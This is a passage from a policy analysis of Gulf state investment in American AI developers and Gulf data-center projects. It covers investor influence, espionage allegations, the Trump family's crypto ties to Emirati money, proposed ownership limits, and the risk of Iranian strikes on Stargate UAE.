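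G42's case is good evidence that American pressure can change a Gulf company's plans, but the money went from an American company to an Emirati one. Much of the pressure also came from limited access to chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that the Emirates' ties to China had limited their access to American chips under President Biden. The case therefore doesn't show that selling shares in American developers to Gulf funds has the same effect.

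A more convincing version of the argument treats permission to invest in America as a reward for foreign investors who distance themselves from China. Biden's officials were reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions in 2023, including deals by Mubadala, a part-owner of G42, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. Trump later made the exchange explicit in the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), promising to ease restrictions on foreign investors in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries.

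But under the same memorandum, Washington welcomes passive investment from everyone without that condition. A Gulf fund can buy a small stake in OpenAI or Anthropic without giving up anything in China. Washington gains leverage only over larger deals that need its approval, or investors who would lose a lot if it froze their American assets.

### Promises and verification

G42's account of its break with China leaves some doubt. The company denied the New York Times report and said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies. The Decoder, however, listed Huawei among G42's partners and reported that G42 had been approaching American suppliers to move away from Chinese hardware. Both accounts could be true if G42 was still winding down old contracts. American officials may also have checked more than they have made public.

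Sacks called the approach "trust but verify" and said in The National (2025) that an inspector could simply visit a data center and count the racks, which are about 2.4 meters tall and hold servers weighing 1,600 kilograms. Counting would show whether somebody had removed the chips, but not whether a state fund also invests in Chinese AI companies or what its managers tell Chinese partners, which matters more when the fund owns part of an American developer. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and seven other Democratic senators asked for protections for human rights and against the export of the technology to Russia or China.

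Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a partial shift toward the United States. He said the Emirates had kept their highest-level technology partnerships for American companies, but Chinese companies were still very interested in the region and had compelling products to sell.

In January 2026, Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica, a State Department program to secure the supply chains for AI and chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists membership among the commitments meant to reassure American regulators. But membership is based on what a country can contribute to industry and involves no shared defense commitments, according to eWeek's *Qatar, UAE Join US Tech Supply Chain Initiative*. The UAE Embassy reports that 35 countries at a later summit signed a joint statement supporting private research and resilient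 supply chains, but a country could support both and still buy from Huawei.

The war in Iran has tested the partnership. CSIS's Joseph Farsakh writes that Gulf advisers now ask whether siding with Washington protected their countries or made them targets. Iran attacked the Emirates, which had the closest ties to the United States and Israel, more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence but thinks they are unlikely to redirect their technology investments. The early signs support him. As of March 12, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies, Epoch AI reported, and a $20 billion data-center partnership between the Qatar Investment Authority and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, is going ahead. Continued investment shows that Gulf funds still find American AI attractive,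 but their governments might not side with Washington in a dispute with China.

### Adding computing in the United States

The capacity argument is that America's lead over China depends on having more computing capacity, which is very expensive, and that foreign money lets American companies build more of it. Trump's memorandum says investment from allies with large sovereign wealth funds helps ensure that AI is "built, created, and grown right here in the United States".

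The most specific commitment is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The Emirates agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in their own country. They plan a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, so if they finish it and keep the promise, they would support at least 5 GW in the United States. At $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $150 billion to $300 billion. It would be 5% to 10% of the 50 to 100 GW that forecasters expect American AI to need in 2030. The Emirates might not pay the full amount, because a fund could help finance a site while banks supplied most of the money.

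The larger totals are less informative about AI because they include other industries. The Emirates have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy, biotechnology and manufacturing as well as AI. Their direct investment in the country was $35 billion in 2023, one-fortieth of the pledge, although direct investment excludes bonds and small shareholdings. The $200 billion in deals announced in May 2025 includes $14.5 billion for Boeing aircraft and $60 billion for oil and gas production.

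Some foreign state money pays for no new construction. Mubadala's payment for Anthropic shares, for example, went to FTX's creditors. MGX and its partners paid about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers. Most of that presumably went to the previous owners and lenders, though the new owners can pay for expansion later. Foreign investment adds much more to American capacity when it buys new shares from a developer or funds loans for a new site.

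The capacity argument also fails if power, chips or memory limits growth before money does, as seems likely for the next few years. Extra money would then mostly help one company outbid another for the same chips. Lennart Heim of RAND estimates that the Abu Dhabi campus would need up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. That is about six times as many as OpenAI's Abilene site can hold. If chips are scarce, a deal that adds 5 GW in each country could leave other American sites with fewer chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answers that only data-center operators and cloud companies approved by Washington may run the Emirati sites, so American companies would still control much of that computing.

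Supporters can reply that even a small investment from shareholders matters because lenders will add to it. This helps smaller cloud companies most. For the country as a whole, Epoch AI judged Gulf investment "significant, but not critical". The United States built most of its lead in computing with the hyperscalers' money, and would very probably have kept that lead without Gulf money.

### Profits without a say

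The passive-stake argument is for people who accept that the money is useful but worry about who provides it. A foreign state can harm the United States through a developer by controlling its decisions or learning its secrets. A passive stake gives the state no control and no access to secrets, only a financial return. Trump's memorandum takes this position, and Amodei similarly promised his employees that any Gulf investment would be "purely financial".

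Even The Intercept, which opposes the deal, thinks MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably small and its influence limited. But the shares don't fully meet the memorandum's definition of passive shares, which have "no voting, board, or other governance rights". Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each. It also has Class N shares, which pay the same but generally carry no votes and belong mainly to business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company could have sold Gulf funds only Class N shares in its private rounds, though anyone can buy Class A shares on the stock market.

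The votes matter little for now because the founders hold a majority. Their special share will eventually expire, according to thezvi, though probably not for many years. A 3% stake would then carry about 3% of the votes, still far from control.

Amodei considered an investor's informal influence a bigger problem than its votes. He wrote that an investor's implicit promise to join future rounds gives it "some soft power" and makes its requests harder to refuse. He also worried that Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums without agreeing to other conditions. These concerns weaken the passive-stake argument most for the companies to which the competition argument applies best, because a developer that would fall behind without Gulf money is also the least able to refuse the investor's later requests.

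Anthropic has since become much less vulnerable. On the day it listed, Amodei said the company would not bend to "business or political pressure" and that going public had strengthened its finances, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It will still need more money to meet its computing commitments, but it can look for it elsewhere, including from bondholders, who get interest but no votes. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes to win an investment-grade credit rating and borrow, and thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are one step below that grade.

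## What is the national-security case against it?

The strongest security argument against Gulf money is that a developer that will soon need more of it may give in to an investor's wishes without a vote. OpenAI is in that position now. There is less evidence that investors would pass secrets to China. The allegations about the Emirati company G42 are serious, but none involves secrets a fund learned as a shareholder in an AI developer. Emirati money has also gone to a business that President Trump's family co-owns. By December 2026 no inquiry had established whether that money affected American policy.

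### Influence without a vote

OpenAI's autumn funding round shows how a developer can come to depend on one group of investors. The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reported that MGX and other Emirati funds had discussed investing up to $10 billion, a third of the $30 billion OpenAI wanted at the time. The target later fell to between $15 billion and $20 billion, so $10 billion would be half to two-thirds of it. OpenAI hasn't said how much the Emiratis invested.

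At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10 billion buys only about 0.8% of OpenAI. The funds would have few votes, but OpenAI might not complete the round without them. If they wanted OpenAI to give an Emirati agency early access to a new model, they could ask and then take a few extra weeks to confirm their investment, without threatening anyone. OpenAI's managers might also avoid decisions that could offend the funds without being asked, and then outsiders would have no request to discover.

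The funds would have less influence if OpenAI could turn to other investors, and BlackRock, Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's endowment were in talks about the same round. But OpenAI is losing money so fast that it will probably need to raise more soon.

Promised contracts can add to the pressure. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies and companies, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. The funding round was still open, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the signing. OpenAI could now lose customers as well as investment in a dispute with Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that either deal depended on the other. OpenAI also has some bargaining power, because Abu Dhabi wants its technology.

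A threat to sell shares is less powerful. When a fund sells, another investor buys the shares and the developer loses no cash. The sale hurts the developer mainly if it lowers the price shortly before the developer sells new shares. If the price fell 5%, a developer raising $50 billion would have to issue about 5% more shares. The fund would also lose money on any shares it kept. A 5% fall would cost it about $1.4 billion on a stake of $27 billion, the earlier estimate of MGX's holding in Anthropic.

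Gulf News describes Gulf funds as patient investors that plan over years rather than quarters. Such investors have little reason to threaten a quick sale, but MGX may sell some of its holdings for ordinary commercial reasons. In October its board discussed selling some to give its own investors early returns, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

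No Gulf fund is known to have forced an American AI developer to change a decision. The closest example from another technology company is Uber, which took $3.5 billion from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in 2016 and gave the fund's head a board seat. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. A year later Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the murder a "mistake" in an interview with Axios and compared it to a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He withdrew the remark after public criticism.

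Nobody has shown that the Saudi fund influenced what Khosrowshahi said. He had also pulled out of a Saudi investment conference soon after the murder, so the investment didn't stop him from distancing himself from the kingdom. Uber's case mostly shows how hard this kind of influence is to prove, since an executive who is careful not to offend an investor may never admit it.

The United States also has leverage over Gulf investors. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales to the Emirates only after pressing them to fulfill their investment pledges. A fund that bullied an American developer could put future chip sales at risk.

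### What investors might learn and pass on

An investor considering buying billions of dollars of private shares in an AI developer usually wants to see the company's sales forecasts and spending plans. A rival government could learn from these how much computing power the developer expects to have and when. Model weights or details of the developer's security would be much more useful to that government, but an investor doesn't need them to value the company.

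Anything MGX learns could easily reach G42. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, attended MGX's October board meeting. G42's past dealings with China therefore matter even if MGX has done nothing wrong.

The next table separates what a court has established from what journalists and researchers have reported.

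| Claim | Public evidence | How the information was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| A Twitter manager gave Saudi Arabia private data about its critics | a jury convicted him in 2022 | payments to an employee |
| The Emirati government spied on users of the app ToTok | press investigations and academic research | through the app |
| G42 gave Huawei technology that extended the range of Chinese missiles | anonymous accounts of US intelligence | G42's dealings with Huawei |
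| A state fund passed on secrets it learned as a shareholder in an American AI developer | none known | not applicable |

In the Twitter case, Saudi Arabia gave the manager, Ahmad Abouammo, a luxury watch and $300,000. A Saudi prince's company was a major Twitter shareholder at the time, but the Saudis got the data by paying an employee. A government that wants an AI developer's secrets could do the same without owning a share.

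In 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, to track people's conversations and movements. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later linked the app to Tahnoon and G42. According to The Intercept, a former G42 engineer told Wired that AI had analyzed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. ToTok's co-creator defended the app and denied knowing of any links to Emirati intelligence, and G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

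If these reports are right, they are strong evidence that people close to MGX's chairman have used a technology company for surveillance, but much weaker evidence that MGX would give an American developer's secrets to China. The Wire China reports that ToTok used technology from a Beijing company, but in that case the technology went from China to the Emirates.

The missile allegation is closer to what critics fear. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 about G42 supplying technology to Huawei. China's military allegedly used the technology to improve its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, names the PL-15 and PL-17, which reportedly outrange some American missiles by a wide margin. The US government hasn't published the intelligence, so outsiders can't judge how reliable it is.

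The alleged transfer came before G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers in late 2023, but doubts remain about how complete that break was. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report that IBTimes UK dates to June 2026, cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. Bloomberg identified the firm as Lunate, also in Abu Dhabi. The Democrats suggest that G42 was trying to hide its ties to Beijing. G42 had promised to divest, and the move took the holdings off its books but did much less to separate Abu Dhabi from China.

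CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* recommends asking what Emirati technology companies other than G42 are doing to separate from China. When the fund takes a stake in an AI developer, a more direct safeguard would be to keep technical information from the fund and anyone who also works for G42. That wouldn't stop a government from bribing an employee, but it would remove the extra risk from the investment.

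### Helping autocratic governments

Some critics object to Gulf investment even if the funds never seek influence or secrets, because the profits go to governments without elections or a free press. The Emirates score 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties. The State Department's 2024 human rights report found credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and harassment of people abroad.

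The profits are large for a company but small for these states. MGX's gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic is about 0.4% of the more than $5 trillion that the four richest Gulf states' funds hold, and MGX's outside investors may get part of that gain. A gain that size is unlikely to change what the Emirati government can afford.

Better access to AI could matter more. Gulf News lists early use of the newest tools among the benefits local companies get from partnerships with leading developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that such tools could be dangerous in the hands of an autocracy. A ruler needs soldiers, police and informers to carry out orders, and some will refuse to do terrible things, which limits what the ruler can do. Platformer quotes Amodei's warning that "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits".

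Amodei also applies part of this concern to democracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes his view that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In 2024 he wrote that democracies need to lead in AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. By that standard, the Emirates' treatment of dissidents is a reason for concern even though the country isn't competing with the United States to build the most powerful AI.

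He admitted the conflict in his 2025 memo to employees, writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". According to The Intercept, he dismissed the charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" and said critics misunderstood the issues. His argument is reasonable about profits, because almost any large company makes money for some shareholders with bad records, but it doesn't answer the concern about access to the technology.

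OpenAI faces a similar tension. In May 2025 it launched a program to help countries build "democratic AI", which it presented as an alternative to authoritarian versions, and that same month the Emirates became the program's first partner. A supporter could say that American companies can set terms of use in Abu Dhabi, while Chinese suppliers might set none.

But a government can get AI tools without owning part of a developer. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX have set up access to Claude for their staff, as any business customer can. The Emirates have also built their own model, Falcon. Limiting how governments may use AI for surveillance would therefore address this danger more directly than limiting who may own shares.

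### Emirati money and the Trump family's company

CFIUS reviews and chip export licenses protect the country only if officials decide them on national-security grounds. Critics say Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, has put that in doubt. Trump, his sons and members of Steve Witkoff's family founded the company in 2024, and Witkoff is now Trump's special envoy.

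On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, Eric Trump signed an agreement to sell 49% of World Liberty for $500 million to Aryam Investment 1, a company that Tahnoon backs. IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities tied to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and Edelman of G42 joined World Liberty's five-member board. Digital token sales were World Liberty's only source of revenue at the time, and Aryam got no right to the proceeds of future sales.

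The Trump family also benefited from a deal by MGX. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, World Liberty's digital currency. World Liberty promises to redeem each USD1 for a dollar and can earn interest on the dollars it holds in the meantime. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and the Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it.

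The Democrats list ten policy actions in 2025 and 2026 that benefited the Emirates. The table shows four of them, with another possible reason for each.

| Decision | Why critics connect it to the money | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster CFIUS reviews, May 2025 | the Emirates had long lobbied for them | they also help investors from other friendly countries |
| Repeal of a rule limiting chip exports, May 2025 | the Emirates could buy three to four times as many chips | the rule limited many other countries too |
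| License for G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, November 2025 | Tahnoon chairs G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got a similar license |
| MGX's 15% of TikTok's American business, January 2026 | MGX had done business with World Liberty | Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake also got 15% each |

These explanations don't rule out influence. Saudi Arabia, for example, is a poor comparison, because in 2021 its state fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. But the order of events can't show why officials made these decisions.

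World Liberty confirmed the sale to Aryam but denies that it was connected to chip policy. Its spokesperson, David Wachsman, called the claim of a connection "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. A person familiar with Tahnoon's investment said nobody had discussed it with Trump and that it used no G42 money. In a CBS interview on November 8, 2026, Trump acknowledged that he co-owns World Liberty but said he knew nothing about it. He answered "I don't know" when asked whether foreign investors might think they were buying influence.

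No inquiry had proved an exchange of money for policy by December 2026. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) notes that their report didn't establish one. In another inquiry, Ro Khanna, a Democrat in the House minority, requested documents from World Liberty. The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* makes that inquiry sound more official than it was.

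Investigators will have more power after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. On November 18, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Donald Trump Jr. to preserve his records. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, can't issue subpoenas until January (Smith, 2026, *Garcia Tells Trump's Sons, Kushner, Top Officials To Preserve Records*). IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal has given World Liberty until January 4 to hand over records. The White House calls the planned investigations a sham, and its counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia that efforts to intimidate officials could be criminal.

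In October 2026, a shareholder of Circle, a digital-currency company like World Liberty, sued on Circle's behalf. The shareholder claims that the World Liberty and Binance deals violated the Constitution's ban on certain payments from foreign states to federal officials. Circle says it didn't authorize the suit, and no court has ruled on the claim.

Even if investigators prove that the money bought influence, a ban on foreign stakes in AI developers wouldn't have prevented it, because Aryam bought part of a cryptocurrency company. Requiring presidents and senior officials to sell such businesses would address the problem more directly, though it wouldn't limit a fund's influence over OpenAI.

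### Why one company's refusal isn't enough

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX. Each company can reasonably conclude that one small stake does little harm, but together the stakes might give three leading US AI developers a reason to argue against a policy that Washington wanted and Abu Dhabi opposed. MGX could also compare private forecasts from competing companies, at least while they were raising money privately.

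Gulf money that one developer refuses can go to its rivals, as Amodei's case for accepting it implies. So only a rule that covers every developer would reduce the industry's total dependence on Abu Dhabi.

MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, described its role differently after the October board meeting, saying it backs "the builders of a more intelligent and prosperous world". An investor with stakes in several competitors also has less reason to help one of them at the others' expense. The dependence isn't industry-wide, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses.

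A common rule could limit how much of a developer any foreign state may own. The United States already limits foreign ownership of airlines to 25% of the voting shares. A limit that high would not affect AI developers, because the known state stakes in them are 1% or 2% at most. Under a 1% limit, MGX would have to sell about a third of its estimated stake in Anthropic, worth about $9 billion at the first day's closing price. The rule would have to combine the holdings of all of a state's funds, or MGX could transfer shares to Mubadala.

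But a limit on ownership could miss the influence that matters most, because the Emirati funds could provide half of OpenAI's autumn round and gain less than 1% of the company. A limit on the share of a funding round that one state may provide would work better. With a 10% limit, the Emirates could contribute at most $2 billion to a $20 billion round, and OpenAI would have to raise the remaining $8 billion of their half elsewhere. OpenAI might then depend more on suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon, or build more slowly.

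Disclosure would cost developers much less. Congress could require them to publish every foreign state's stake and its share of each funding round, along with any large contracts with that state's government. Outsiders could then see whether contracts tended to follow investments. A developer might lose investors who value their privacy, or have to accept a lower price from them. Disclosure also wouldn't reveal requests made in private. But Congress would have trouble choosing a sensible limit without this information, so disclosure is the better place to start.

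The government could also make it easier for developers to raise money from allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies combine their capital markets, power supplies and supply chains, and approve one another's infrastructure investments faster. It advises against subsidizing the industry with scarce public money. The proposal aims to keep more of the build-out in democracies, not to speed it up overall.

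Governments would first have to agree on who counts as an ally. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues want a coalition of democracies, which would exclude the Emirates. Trump's investment policy gives more weight to independence from China, so the Emirates could qualify if they have really broken with Chinese suppliers. Singapore, whose fund GIC owns part of Anthropic, is a close American partner but not a full democracy.

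Money from allied countries may also be harder to get when a developer most needs it. Norway's state fund holds about $2 trillion, but it invests mostly in listed shares and bonds. It could buy Anthropic's stock today, but OpenAI probably can't count on much money from the fund until it also goes public.

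## What changes when the data centers themselves are built abroad?

A data center in the Gulf gives the host country physical control over chips and models, which owning shares in a developer does not. It also gives the host's enemies a target. Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the region in March 2026, and Iran has since threatened others. Even so, work on the biggest project, Stargate UAE, has continued, and Gulf funds have kept buying shares in American developers. Allied democracies would be safer hosts, but most take longer to get a site running.

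### What each side gets

The Gulf states offer American AI companies land, electricity and money. In return they get advanced chips and computing on their own soil, which they hope will make their economies less dependent on oil. The largest deal dates from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5 GW campus there (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). A consortium led by G42, the Emirati AI company, is building it. The Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

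The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says it will be big enough to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

Soliman (2026) notes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Gulf states often put up the capital for such sites, so the American companies risk less of their own. Epoch AI suspects that some companies plan data centers in the Gulf mainly to build ties with the region's state funds. OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, gives a different account in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), saying that talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 with the question of where enough chips and energy would come from. Both accounts could be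 true, since OpenAI needs both computing and investors.

Saudi Arabia works through Humain, the AI company that its Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of computing by 2030. Its first agreement with the chip maker Nvidia covered up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. CSIS gives a figure of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a cabinet of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so 600,000 of them would need about 1.2 GW, and the CSIS figure must describe a bigger plan than the original 500 MW.

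### Export licenses and deliveries

American companies need a license from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. A license covers a particular buyer and quantity, and officials can attach conditions, such as site security or limits on who may use the chips. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms of such licenses are generally confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

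Those licenses are small compared with the plans. At TrendForce's rate, 35,000 chips draw about 68 MW, a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. The preliminary deal of May 2025 would have let the Emirates import 500,000 chips a year, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Each year's chips would draw almost 1 GW. G42 would have received a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle the rest.

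The first chips had reached the Emirates by May 2026, according to Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, quoted in Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*. He expected more within months but didn't give a number.

Construction also seems to have gone well. Greg Jasmin of Khazna, which is building the site, said in August that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that customers would get their capacity in 2026. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna had stored hundreds of pieces of equipment at the site before the war disrupted shipping. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the first 200 MW as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company as saying that work had never stopped. But The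 National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that month that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and the confident accounts come from companies with a stake in the project.

| Project | Goal | First stage | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 200 MW in 2026 | almost finished in October, opening unconfirmed |
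| Rest of the UAE–US campus | another 4 GW | no public date | redesign under way |
| Humain | 1.9 GW by 2030 | 18,000 chips, about 35 MW | license for 35,000 chips, deliveries unclear |

### Is Gulf power cheap?

Soliman calls the Gulf's energy the cheapest and most abundant on the planet. But Epoch AI cites a finding by Amelia Michael of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States, and that the harsh environment and small local workforce make building there harder. Both could be right if Soliman means the cost of extracting oil and gas and Michael means the price data centers pay for electricity.

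New Emirati power plants look cheap. The state companies Masdar and Ewec have financed a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries and should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. In the earlier American example, slightly less solar and battery equipment cost $8.7 billion. With the same yearly charge of 10%, the Emirati project would produce electricity for about $70 per MWh before maintenance, compared with $80 for on-site gas in the United States. That assumes it delivers a full gigawatt at every hour, which no solar plant of this size has yet done. Two state companies are also building a 1 GW gas plant for data centers, with $980 million of financing.

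But the country doesn't have much spare electricity. It used about 173 TWh in 2025, including 3 TWh for data centers. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 TWh a year, and the whole campus would use 44 TWh, equal to a quarter of the country's 2025 use. The National argues that the Emirates' real advantage is coordination, because state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

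Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center, and their results give that view some support. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million over its life, while opening a year late would cost $550 million. They estimated, before accounting for the war, that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. The Emirates ranked first among ten countries, but the two-month lead explains at most about a third of the Emirates' advantage over the United States. Because a long delay costs more than expensive electricity, Michael's finding gives good reason to doubt claims about cheap power but less reason to expect companies to stay away.

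### The case against building in the Gulf

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also argued that the largest AI clusters belong in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned that an autocratic host could seize the data center when competition over AI became intense, or steal a model's weights and perhaps pass them to China. Even if it did neither, the possibility would give its ruler influence over American AI, much as oil gave Middle Eastern governments influence over the United States in the 1970s.

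Supporters of the Gulf projects answer that American companies will run the machines. A government that seized Stargate UAE would lose those companies' engineers and newest models, along with any future chip licenses. The seized chips would also lose most of their value within about six years. This argument is strong in ordinary times, because the Emirates want a long-lasting AI industry, but much weaker in the crisis Aschenbrenner had in mind, when a few months of computing might matter more to a government than its next shipment of chips.

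How much a host could gain from a threat depends on its share of the world's computing. Based on the earlier rough estimate of 45 GW for the world's current AI power capacity, Stargate UAE's 1 GW would be about 2% of the total, and the full campus would be 11%. The campus's share will be smaller by the time it is finished, because other countries are building too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share could do real damage if the host could credibly take it offline.

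American operators offer less protection against theft of model weights. G42 will have built the data centers where the weights are stored, and inspectors who count racks wouldn't detect a copied file. They would also have trouble noticing a Chinese company that rented the chips through an intermediary, which is one of the fears critics raised about the 2025 deal. License conditions can require operators to check their customers. OpenAI could also keep its most advanced models in the United States and run older ones in Abu Dhabi, though this would give the Emirates less of what they want.

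Supporters add that China will sell chips if Washington refuses, though that is not yet realistic for projects this large. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues estimate that China made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and that it has enough power and land at home to run all the chips it can make. Beijing could still offer the Gulf models, networks and smaller data centers now, and more chips later if its factories catch up.

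Soliman's other argument is about distance. A message takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. The difference of about an eighth of a second could matter for live translation or robots, but hardly matters for an agent that works for several minutes. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues don't consider such delays significant for most AI uses today.

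### Data centers as targets

The war with Iran showed that a third country can be a bigger danger to data centers abroad than the host government, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, none of them AI sites. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Its services in the region still hadn't fully recovered in September.

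Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites that it considered military targets. CSIS reports that Amazon's infrastructure in the region was processing targeting data for the American military while also serving Gulf banks and government offices. Iran would have had a military reason to strike such a site even if the host state stayed out of the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

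Soliman thinks the Gulf can defend its data centers. By May 6 Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones had failed to hit anything. But a large data center can't move, and an attacker can send many drones at once. If each drone independently had a 5% chance of getting through, 20 drones would have a 64% chance of landing at least one hit. One hit might not destroy a building, but damage to cooling or power equipment could shut it down for months.

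Emirati officials are now changing the plan. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the 5 GW campus will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country. Some of the buildings may go underground or inside mountains, with air defenses and backup power and cooling. G42 says the work is proceeding as planned. Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own grid connection and backup equipment. Training one model across them would also require very fast fiber links.

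Phillips-Robins and his colleagues modeled how the war might change the value of an Emirati data center.

| Scenario | Delay | Extra cost of buildings and equipment other than computers | War insurance, share of capital cost per year | Value compared with an American site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

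Khazna's account suggests that the first phase avoided even the six-month delay. Later phases look closer to the long-war scenario, because officials are redesigning them and the fighting could resume. Insurance could also cost more than the model assumes. One estimate put the price of war cover after the war began at $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that were a yearly rate, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year, more than twice the typical electricity bill for a site of that size.

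### Where the conflict stands

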